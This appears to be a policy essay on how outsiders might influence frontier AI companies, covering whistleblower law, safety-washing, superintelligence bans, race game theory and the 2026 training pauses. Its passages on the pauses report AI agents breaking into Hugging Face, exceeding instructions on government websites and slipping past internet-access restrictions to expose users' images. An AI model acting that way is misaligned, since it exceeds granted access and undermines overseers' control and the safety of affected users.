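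Outsiders cannot check how common these fears are. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 16,000 employees in July, according to the LinkedIn figures behind the percentages above, and "many" could mean fifty of them or five thousand. Staff were also discussing whether to use future models only inside the company. That would protect the public from misuse, but Anthropic pointed out that it does not make a model safe. No customer or independent researcher would use the most dangerous models, so employees would be almost the only people who could see what those models do.

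### Whom the law protects

An employee who wants to report a danger has to check whether the law covers her job, the danger and the person she plans to tell.

| Law | Who has protection | For reporting what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate |
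| New York labour law | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers and public bodies |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company or an authority, and the public as a last resort |
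| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, and contractors too in a later version | Breaches of federal law, security failures, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Congress, federal authorities and managers |

None of the American laws in the table protects a person who goes to the press. The EU directive protects them if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But it works through the national laws of member states, so it is little use to a researcher in San Francisco.

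The largest gap in whistleblower protection is for warnings about conduct that is dangerous but legal. Suppose an engineer in California learns that her company is about to train a much stronger model with monitoring she considers far too weak. The company never promised better monitoring, and no law requires it. If she is not on the safety staff, SB 53 does not cover her. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group the law protects. California's general whistleblower law covers every employee, but only for reports of illegal conduct. If she does work on safety, SB 53 protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger could reach the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Coxon, who trained models and accused nobody of breaking the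 law, would probably have had no protection for taking the same warning to the Attorney General.

Other places have narrowed this gap. New York protects people who report a serious danger to the public even if nobody has broken the law. Britain, where much of Google DeepMind's staff works, does too. The gap is also smaller in the EU because the AI Act requires the most advanced developers to reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a grave danger is more likely to be breaking the law.

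The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would close the gap nationally. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double the pay she had lost, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Legisletter listed no action on the bill since its referral to committee. That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, usually in December. In mid-September, ARI and the other groups still listed whistleblower protections among the measures that deserved Congress's attention.

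Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to go further, note that federal employees have had this kind of protection for decades and that courts have not made them wait for a catastrophe. But if an engineer tells the Justice Department about a danger that is legal, she may keep her job, but the officials have no law to enforce. In the condition C < pS + R, her report raises p, the chance that someone discovers the danger, while S is still zero. Whistleblower protection therefore works best alongside laws that forbid the dangerous conduct.

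### What speaking out costs

Companies have good reasons to keep some secrets. Publishing a model's weaknesses could help criminals, and a leak of its weights could itself be a disaster. But companies write confidentiality agreements broadly, and an employee who is unsure what she may say will usually say nothing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups have backed Senator Grassley's bill, which he says would address the chilling effect of such agreements.

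Being paid in shares discourages employees from speaking out even when no contract forbids it. An employee with $8 million of shares that vest evenly over four years gives up $2 million for each year she leaves early. If she stays, her shares lose value whenever a safety delay disappoints investors. Anthropic's listing partly has the opposite effect, because employees who can sell their shares can afford to resign. Therefore, many of the people best able to protest have already profited from the company.

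Retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still at the company.

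Resigning also removes a critic from the company. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which removes the people who might have reformed it. In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that of about 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on the safety of future, more powerful AI, only about 16 remained. Some of those who left continued to work on safety, including Leike, who moved to Anthropic to lead a similar team, but OpenAI was left with fewer people who would object to its decisions.

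Staff may also become easier to replace. According to the July letter, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, a company will soon need far fewer researchers to build its next model, and a threat to leave by a few hundred of them will matter much less. Fewer people will also be there to notice when something goes wrong.

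## The case that these companies cannot be steered

Sceptics doubt that pressure on one company at a time will ever slow the development of more capable models. Outsiders have won some concessions from the largest developers. Attorneys general kept OpenAI under its nonprofit's control, and Google's staff ended a military contract, but sceptics point out that neither concession slowed that development. Some blame the way the companies raise money or handle critics. Others blame the technology itself, or object to private control of it however well the companies behave.

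### Capital and selection

The argument from money works like natural selection, so nobody in it has to be greedy or dishonest.

1. Training the leading models takes so much money that only technology giants and very large investors can supply it.
2. They supply it to the companies that promise the highest returns, and they can move their money and computing power to a rival.
3. Some safety goals lower returns, because they delay a launch or use up computing power.
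4. A company that accepts such goals therefore raises less, trains weaker models and loses customers, until it is no longer among the companies that outsiders need to influence.

Small handicaps to growth add up over several years. In an invented example, two developers start with equal computing power. One doubles its computing power every year, while the other accepts safety goals that limit its growth to 80% a year. After four years, the first has 16 times its starting amount and the second has 10.5 times, about a third less.

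The second premise is the weakest. Investors don't know which company will earn the most, and some founders can ignore them. Meta has lost more than $60 billion on virtual reality since 2020, and Mark Zuckerberg still runs the company, which is one of the largest AI developers. A company that can afford those losses could also afford a very expensive safety programme if its leader wanted one. Selection also needs many companies and a long time to work. With about five developers and a few years, a lucky discovery or a good hire may matter more than any disadvantage from caution.

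The fourth premise fails when every company bears the same cost, so the argument is much stronger against promises and campaigns aimed at a single company than against a law that binds them all. Sceptics answer that the companies will block such a law. Whether they can depends on how well their lobbying works.

### Whether Anthropic refutes the argument

Anthropic began as a more cautious alternative to OpenAI, but its sales have overtaken OpenAI's and investors value it more highly. On a simple reading of the selection argument, it should have run short of money or dropped out of the lead.

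A milder version of the argument is still plausible. Anthropic may have become a leading AI company by giving up whatever would have held it back. Many people in the safety movement had understood that it would not push the limits of what AI could do, but in March 2024 it released Claude 3, arguably the most capable set of models then on sale. Its later record also fits this explanation fairly well.

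| Constraint | What it costs Anthropic | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A trust that appoints most directors | Little, while the trustees and managers agree | Survives, though one of the trust's board seats stood empty for months |
| Filters against help with biological weapons | Some computing power, and some harmless requests refused by mistake | Survives |
| Security that could stop hackers working for a state | A great deal, and perhaps more than one company can manage alone | Now only a recommendation for the whole industry |
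| A pledge to stop training if safeguards fall short | Possibly its place among the leaders | Gone since February 2026 |

The cheaper constraints lasted, but the two most expensive did not. Anthropic's training pause in September 2026 fits this pattern less well, because the company no longer had a duty to stop. But the pause covered only some of its training, and nobody outside the company knows what it cost.

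The milder version is also flawed, because its defenders can say that any precaution a company has kept required little sacrifice, and then no evidence would count against them. To make their claim testable, they have to name in advance something that a company will not do. A fair test would be the prediction that no leading developer will let a rival overtake it for the sake of safety. Anthropic's founders have enough votes to prove this wrong by letting a rival overtake the company, but no developer has yet done so.

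### Safety-washing

Critics coined the term "safety-washing", after "greenwashing", for work that makes a company look safer without making its products much safer. They argue that a company can't ignore its staff, the public and legislators because it needs their goodwill. But it can offer them research papers, a safety team and published rules, all of which cost far less than changing which models it trains or when it releases them. Outsiders can read the papers but rarely see the company's decisions, so they may worry less, and legislators may see less need to act. Some critics take jobs on the company's policy team, where they can propose only what their employer will tolerate.

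In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reminding them that each company had said it would stop or pause if its systems became too risky to control (Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026)). On 3 September, his Senate office claimed in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that none of the three had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words".

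That was unfair to OpenAI, which had just paused some of its training. Anthropic would have been a better example. Sanders's office quoted the company's 2023 promise to "pause the scaling" of its models as if it still applied, but six months earlier Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop.

Safety research can mislead in a similar way. Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many AI safety tests rise with a model's general ability. A company can therefore report progress on those tests just by building a more capable model, which it meant to do anyway.

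*Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI*, a forum post from early 2024, compares the companies to the AI that safety researchers fear, which would resist correction and rewrite itself to escape its limits. OpenAI had recently behaved in similar ways: its staff and investors had reversed the board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman, and the company had quietly removed a ban on military work from its policies. A Google DeepMind employee replied that one could say much the same of individual safety researchers. The author answered that a small conflict of interest is more dangerous in an organisation with the companies' money and talent. That is true, but the comparison would fit most large organisations, including governments, and it does not help identify which ones outsiders can influence.

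The best reply to the charge of safety-washing is that voluntary commitments can become enforceable later. OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework voluntarily, and California can now try to enforce it under SB 53. Outsiders with legal powers have also obtained more than voluntary promises, as the attorneys general did from OpenAI and Meta. What outsiders ask for matters too. A company can meet a demand for more safety research by hiring ten people, but it can't as easily fake having let a named outside evaluator finish its tests before a launch.

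### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think even complete sincerity would not be enough. Their 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues roughly as follows.

1. Developers grow AI systems and do not design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it is aiming at.
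2. Rewarding good behaviour does not reliably produce the aims that people had in mind. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating food rich in energy, and people now buy diet drinks, which have the sweetness without the energy.
3. A system far more capable than people, with aims that differ even somewhat from theirs, would take the resources it wanted, and people could not stop it.
4. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first failure with such a system would leave nobody to learn from it.

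If this is right, only a halt to development would help. A company that adopted every proposed safety goal would still cause a disaster, because nobody knows how to build the technology safely.

Many researchers accept the first premise and much of the second, but mostly dispute the last two. They argue that AI has improved in steps, so each generation gives some warning about the next and can help to test it, and that a system with slightly wrong aims need not be lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good behaviour in a system people can still switch off is weak evidence of how a system beyond their control would behave. Neither side can settle this by experiment without building such a system. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic shares much of Yudkowsky and Soares's worry, but he put the odds of extinction well below certainty.

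The value of influencing a company depends less on the overall danger than on how much careful development would reduce it. Making a company careful would achieve little if it cut the chance of disaster from 99% to 95%, but it would be one of the most valuable things anyone could do if it cut the chance from 30% to 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares believe something close to the first pair of figures, and most people who work on influencing the companies must believe something closer to the second.

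The two also make a political argument that does not depend on the technical one. They write in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the book's website, that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and Microsoft would resist and might well replace him, and that if OpenAI did close, another company or country would carry on. They consider the leaders of the top companies too unreliable to make deals with, although they rate Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the least bad, with low confidence. They conclude that a plan "is no plan at all" if it fails when Altman refuses.

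They are probably right about Altman, given how quickly staff and Microsoft overturned his dismissal in 2023, but they may be wrong about Anthropic and Meta, where investors cannot outvote the founders. Either way, they reject asking for the companies' consent. They expect governments to be able to force a company to stop, which is an extreme form of the case for binding law.

### Karpf's objection

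Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, argues that the pace of AI affects everyone's work and safety, so people should be able to remove those who set it. Nobody outside Anthropic can remove Dario Amodei. Karpf's argument does not depend on superintelligence. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but expects good intentions to shift towards the company's interests in predictable ways. He writes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

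Karpf applies this argument to Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. He points out that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are there only because the government requires them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that would soon apply for one, while an evaluator earning the full amount would depend on people with a stake in the company. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved its false accounts.

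The pay problem is real, but it does not rule out effective oversight. Bank examiners earn much less than bankers and still have influence, because a bank that shuts them out breaks the law. Karpf is also too harsh when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block releases. Karpf's principle supports such a power, as long as someone other than Amodei writes the law.

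A harder problem for Karpf's argument is that it concerns who should decide, and an elected government may decide to develop AI faster. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Anyone who accepts the argument because they want caution has to hope that voters and their representatives want it too. More than nine-tenths of the people American AI will affect also cannot vote in American elections, so a decision by Congress would only partly meet Karpf's standard.

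### An international halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want countries to agree to stop the race to superintelligence everywhere at once. They want governments to consult experts on chips, data centres and the monitoring of foreign countries, and to give the AI companies no veto. Their book suggests that nobody should own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international supervision. The leading developers use hundreds of thousands of chips, and very few factories can make them, so inspectors could start with those developers and factories.

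A halt would remove the companies' discretion, and no company could gain by being less careful. But governments would then be in the companies' position, since each would gain by secretly continuing while the others stopped, and no court can fine the United States or China. Past arms agreements have had mixed results. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then built a vast secret weapons programme. Under a 1987 treaty that did allow inspections, the Americans and Soviets destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

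The main obstacle at present is political. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Trump repeated at the United Nations his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, the same week as a state visit by President Xi Jinping of China. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, called that week for a more limited step, an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

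### Sanders's ban on superintelligence

Sanders would start with U.S. law. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas published their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It has four main provisions and goes well beyond his March bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

- It would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence.
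- It would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more calculations, the same figure that the EU uses. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and had set clear rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.
- After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before a public release.
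- People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution.

These penalties would make S, in the condition C < pS + R, about as large as it can be. Prison, unlike a fine on the company, punishes the person who made the decision.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is a serious weakness. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, defines it as any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. The best models on sale arguably do that already, and the new department would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Stan says the bill's text sets a higher bar, requiring a system to beat people in most domains or tasks. The bill also covers systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or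 disempowerment of humanity, but no test could safely confirm that a system can do this.

Two employees, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, publicly supported the bill. The Associated Press thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress (Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026)). The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants Congress to act, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". The bill had no number when the sponsors published it, and there is no sign that it has advanced since. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but unfinished bills lapse then, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump could also veto it.

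The bill would take the decision from the companies and give much of it to a department whose head the president would choose. The pause would end once the department had rules, whether or not anyone had learned to make advanced AI safe. An administration that saw AI as a race could write lenient rules within months. The permanent ban would be harder to weaken, since only Congress could repeal it, but officials would still decide which systems it covered. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the industry, oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement, which the bill would only instruct the government to seek.

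### Public ownership

In June Sanders proposed that the public should own half of each large AI company. Under his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares. His office explains in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that seven commissioners would use the shares' votes to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also asked for equal representation on each company's board.

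A fund that owned half of a company's shares would not always have half the votes. At Anthropic, the founders hold a majority of general votes, so a fund that received ordinary shares would have less than a third of those votes. The bill would have to override the company's charter to give the public a veto.

Ownership would also give the public a reason to oppose caution. The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year, and Sanders estimated that this would start at about $1,000 per person, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). If a safety delay reduced the companies' value by a tenth, each person's payment would eventually fall by about $100. The fund could not sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from the companies' dividends, and Sanders admitted that many of them make no profit yet. Voters waiting for that money might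 want faster growth from the companies.

Trump and OpenAI support the idea of sharing AI's profits, but Sanders also wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no." Government owners do not always say no when they should. Sanders has warned that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, where the state owned and ran the reactor and also supervised its safety. A public owner would need a separate regulator, just as a private one does.

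### Breaking up the companies

No prominent proposal would break up the largest developers to make AI safer. Sanders's ownership bill comes closest, because it would make companies such as Google and Meta separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. The purpose of that separation is to limit the tax to AI.

Supporters of a break-up could argue that smaller companies would have less money to spend on politics and would find fines harder to ignore. But splitting one developer into two adds a competitor to the race. Separating Google's AI business from its search engine would also cut off the profits that let it wait. The AI business would then depend on outside investors for its next model, as OpenAI does, and the selection argument would apply to it more strongly. Separating developers from their suppliers would work better, since a cloud provider that owned no shares in a developer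 would lose less by insisting on safety conditions.

Antitrust action would also be slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in 2024. In September 2025, almost five years after the suit began, the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

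## Will a company accept safety costs that its rivals avoid?

People who trust the companies' promises, people who want binding law and people who think nobody can steer the companies disagree mainly about whether a company will ever hold back a model while its rivals continue. If a company sometimes will, promises, boards and worried employees can achieve a good deal. Otherwise, outsiders have to bind all the companies at once. Game theory makes the disagreement precise, and the events of September to December 2026 are the best test of it so far.

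### Two versions of the race

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between pacing and racing. The table shows invented figures for how much each outcome is worth to each company, with A's figure first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B paces, company A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. The same is true for B, so each company does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they paced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each company gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own. A penalty on racing solves it if the penalty is larger than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, a company that races gets 2.5 if its rival paces and 0.5 if its rival races,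 which is less than the 3 and 1 it would get by pacing.

Now suppose the leaders of both companies also fear that a company racing alone would cause a disaster, which would hurt them too. Racing alone is then worth only 2.5, and the other figures stay the same. A company that expects its rival to pace should pace as well, since 3 is more than 2.5. A company that expects its rival to race should still race, since 2 is more than 1. This is an assurance game, in which each company is willing to pace if it is confident enough that the other will. With these figures, A should pace if it puts the chance that B will pace at two in three or higher. A penalty of just 0.5 for racing would lower that threshold to one in three.

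A company doesn't gain in either game by pacing while its rival races. It would pace alone only if it valued safety for its own sake, or thought a race so dangerous that it would rather lose than take part.

Cooperation is also easier because the companies choose again with every new model. If each company paces until the other races, and then races for good, a company that breaks the pattern gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, even in the prisoner's dilemma. Pacing is then at least as good as racing, as long as there is always at least an even chance of another round. But a leader may think the next model could win the race outright by designing its own successors faster than anyone can follow. That leader will expect few further rounds and have less reason to pace, so cooperation is most likely to fail when it matters most.

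Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the most skill left after subtracting its safety. The winner's safety level is also the chance that no disaster follows. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. A team that loses to a safe winner still gets something, and how much depends on its enmity, which runs from 0 (it does not mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster). With two teams that know each other's skill, the result is

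leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

as long as the lead is smaller than the enmity. A lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 give a safety level of 0.3, so a disaster is 70% likely. If the enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.6. A leader can thus afford more safety when it is further ahead or when its rival minds losing less. The model also has a less obvious result. Teams take greater risks when they know more about one another's skill, because a team that can see it is slightly behind knows how much safety it must give up to win.

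### The September endorsements

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down and set out a three-step plan. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of the next AI, and because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets that nobody had given them. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

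1. Each company gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its work. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while recognising how hard it is to check whether they comply.

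The plan treats the race as an assurance game, in which each company is willing to slow down if it believes the others will too. The evaluators would give each company a reason to believe that the others were slowing down. Amodei did not offer to slow Anthropic for long while everyone else continued.

Other AI leaders answered Dario Amodei's call to slow down within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". He also promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz's list included nobody from Meta.

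The companies gave up nothing by making these endorsements, which would make sense in either game. Every company in the examples prefers joint pacing to joint racing, so even one that meant to cheat would call for everyone to slow down. The leaders also had a political motive, because the midterm elections were 51 days away and members of Congress wanted to act. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

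Altman decided not to take OpenAI public in 2026, saying that it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. OpenAI gave up, at least temporarily, a source of money that Anthropic used two months later. But delaying a listing doesn't require a company to delay a model, and outsiders can't tell how much safety influenced the decision.

David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend the rules in the industry's favour, or an election trick. He and others in Silicon Valley also argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. The two objections are hard to reconcile, because a company that accepted the dare would be doing what Sacks considers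 dangerous. It was still a good dare, because neither game predicts that a company will slow down alone.

Joint action went more slowly. Even before Amodei's essay, Altman had used a staff meeting to raise the idea of a joint pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. He also told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted he would soon find out how hard it is to get every developer to agree.

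### What each company did by December

OpenAI was the first to act, pausing training of its latest models on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026)). In another incident, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images (凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026)).

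Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei published the second part of his essay. The company had put off pretraining its next model from November until January at the earliest, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January disappoints him (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from teams that make models more capable (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems (第一财经, *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发*, 2026).

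| Company | Did its leaders endorse pacing in September? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, Amodei proposed it | Delayed one pretraining run by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models, moved staff to safety work, and began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones |
| OpenAI | Yes, Altman | Paused training and testing of its most capable models, put off its stock market listing |
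| Google | Yes, Hassabis | No known delay |
| SpaceXAI | Yes, Musk | No known delay |
| Meta | Not on the day | No known delay |

The pause on general release is different from the pretraining delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a halt to new launches, which affects sales fairly soon. The pretraining delay concerns a model that does not exist yet. Customers can keep using all of Anthropic's current models.

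### The four tests

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic has held up one training run while its other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

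Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei measures how much Anthropic loses to its rivals, while Lifland measures how much time everyone else gains. A company that delays may lose many customers without making the world much safer, and the test of cost covers only the company's losses.

Investors did not treat the news as costly. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh, after falling below their offer price the week before. One morning's trading is poor evidence, since the essay contained other news and investors may have expected worse. But people who expect self-interest to make companies careful can fairly cite it. If caution reassures investors, a careful company may lose less than proponents of the selection argument assume.

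The 14-day wait could matter more than the pretraining delay, though it looks like the smallest of Anthropic's steps. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic applied the wait to each new model as AI took over more of the research, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Moving a hundred technical staff may also be expensive, because rival companies compete hard for such people.

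OpenAI said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin 2026, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This is plausible, but the company was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that two weeks before the pause, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was so popular. Any chips that the pause freed could serve paying customers.

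It is unclear whether the companies would have acted without outside pressure. OpenAI's pause followed its own accidents so closely that they almost certainly prompted it, though Condon also describes pressure from lawmakers and experts. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it, and if outside pressure didn't either, the delay came from conviction and reveals little about anyone's power over the company. But outsiders had been pressing Anthropic since Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. Democrats were about to take over Congress, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports growing criticism from the safety movement, once the company's closest ally.

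None of Anthropic's new measures has yet lasted long enough to count as durable. The company calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and the pretraining delay may end in January. OpenAI sensibly set a condition for resuming instead of a date, but it alone judged whether it had met the condition.

Outsiders also cannot check much of this. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a sham, somebody inside the company would expose it. That is some reassurance, but nobody should have to depend on it. Evaluators embedded in the company could settle such a question quickly.

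Both companies' actions probably pass the cost test, though nobody knows by how much. OpenAI paused more because of accidents than because of outsiders, and it is unclear why Anthropic delayed. Neither company has passed the durability or checking tests.

### Which game the evidence fits

Amodei defends his idea of a race to the top on safety with an example from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few people have done so, he writes, other companies become "much more interested" in the practice. In the example with two companies, this would raise the value of pacing alone above 1. If that value rose above 2, a company in the assurance game would pace whatever its rival did. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company would still race against a rival that paced, because racing would be worth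 4 and pacing only 3.

Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race for its example to matter, so it draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safeguards. Amodei admits this tension. The recruiting effect is also likely to work best for practices that cost a company less than losing good researchers would, and a long delay might cost far more.

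Fear of disaster seems to influence the companies' decisions, which is evidence for the assurance game. OpenAI's pauses followed frightening accidents, and Amodei cited another company's accident as a reason for his own company to slow down. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued that companies need shared safety standards so that careful ones do not fall behind. A company in an assurance game would say this, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to.

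A company can sincerely fear disaster and still refuse to stop alone. Another of StanislavKrym's readers supposed that Anthropic sees about an 80% chance of things going well if it gets there first, and 60% if somebody else does. Anthropic would then expect stopping alone to make the outcome worse. These are the reader's figures, not Anthropic's, and the argument has the obvious weakness that every company can believe it is the careful one.

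On balance, the short delays fit an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave something up with no guarantee that the other would do the same. Longer delays could turn out differently. The reader who trusted Amodei not to fake a pause made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence, when there would be few chances left to punish him.

If the companies lack assurance about one another, a company that wants its rivals to pace their development needs to show them that it is pacing its own. OpenAI proposes to set capability thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own scores. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the measure is hard to compare between companies. Even a perfect measure would reveal OpenAI's capabilities to rivals, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model,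 such knowledge makes a race more dangerous. OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first threshold or include any enforcement.

### Does antitrust law forbid joint pacing?

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves (per se), such as deals between rivals to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, a judge might view this as two rivals agreeing to withhold better products. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause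 that Anthropic had suggested.

Safety may not be much of a defence in an antitrust case. An American engineers' association once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because the law does not let an industry claim that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies would have to make a very similar claim. Courts have good reason to be suspicious, because an agreement among rivals can also hold safety back. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would have reduced pollution.

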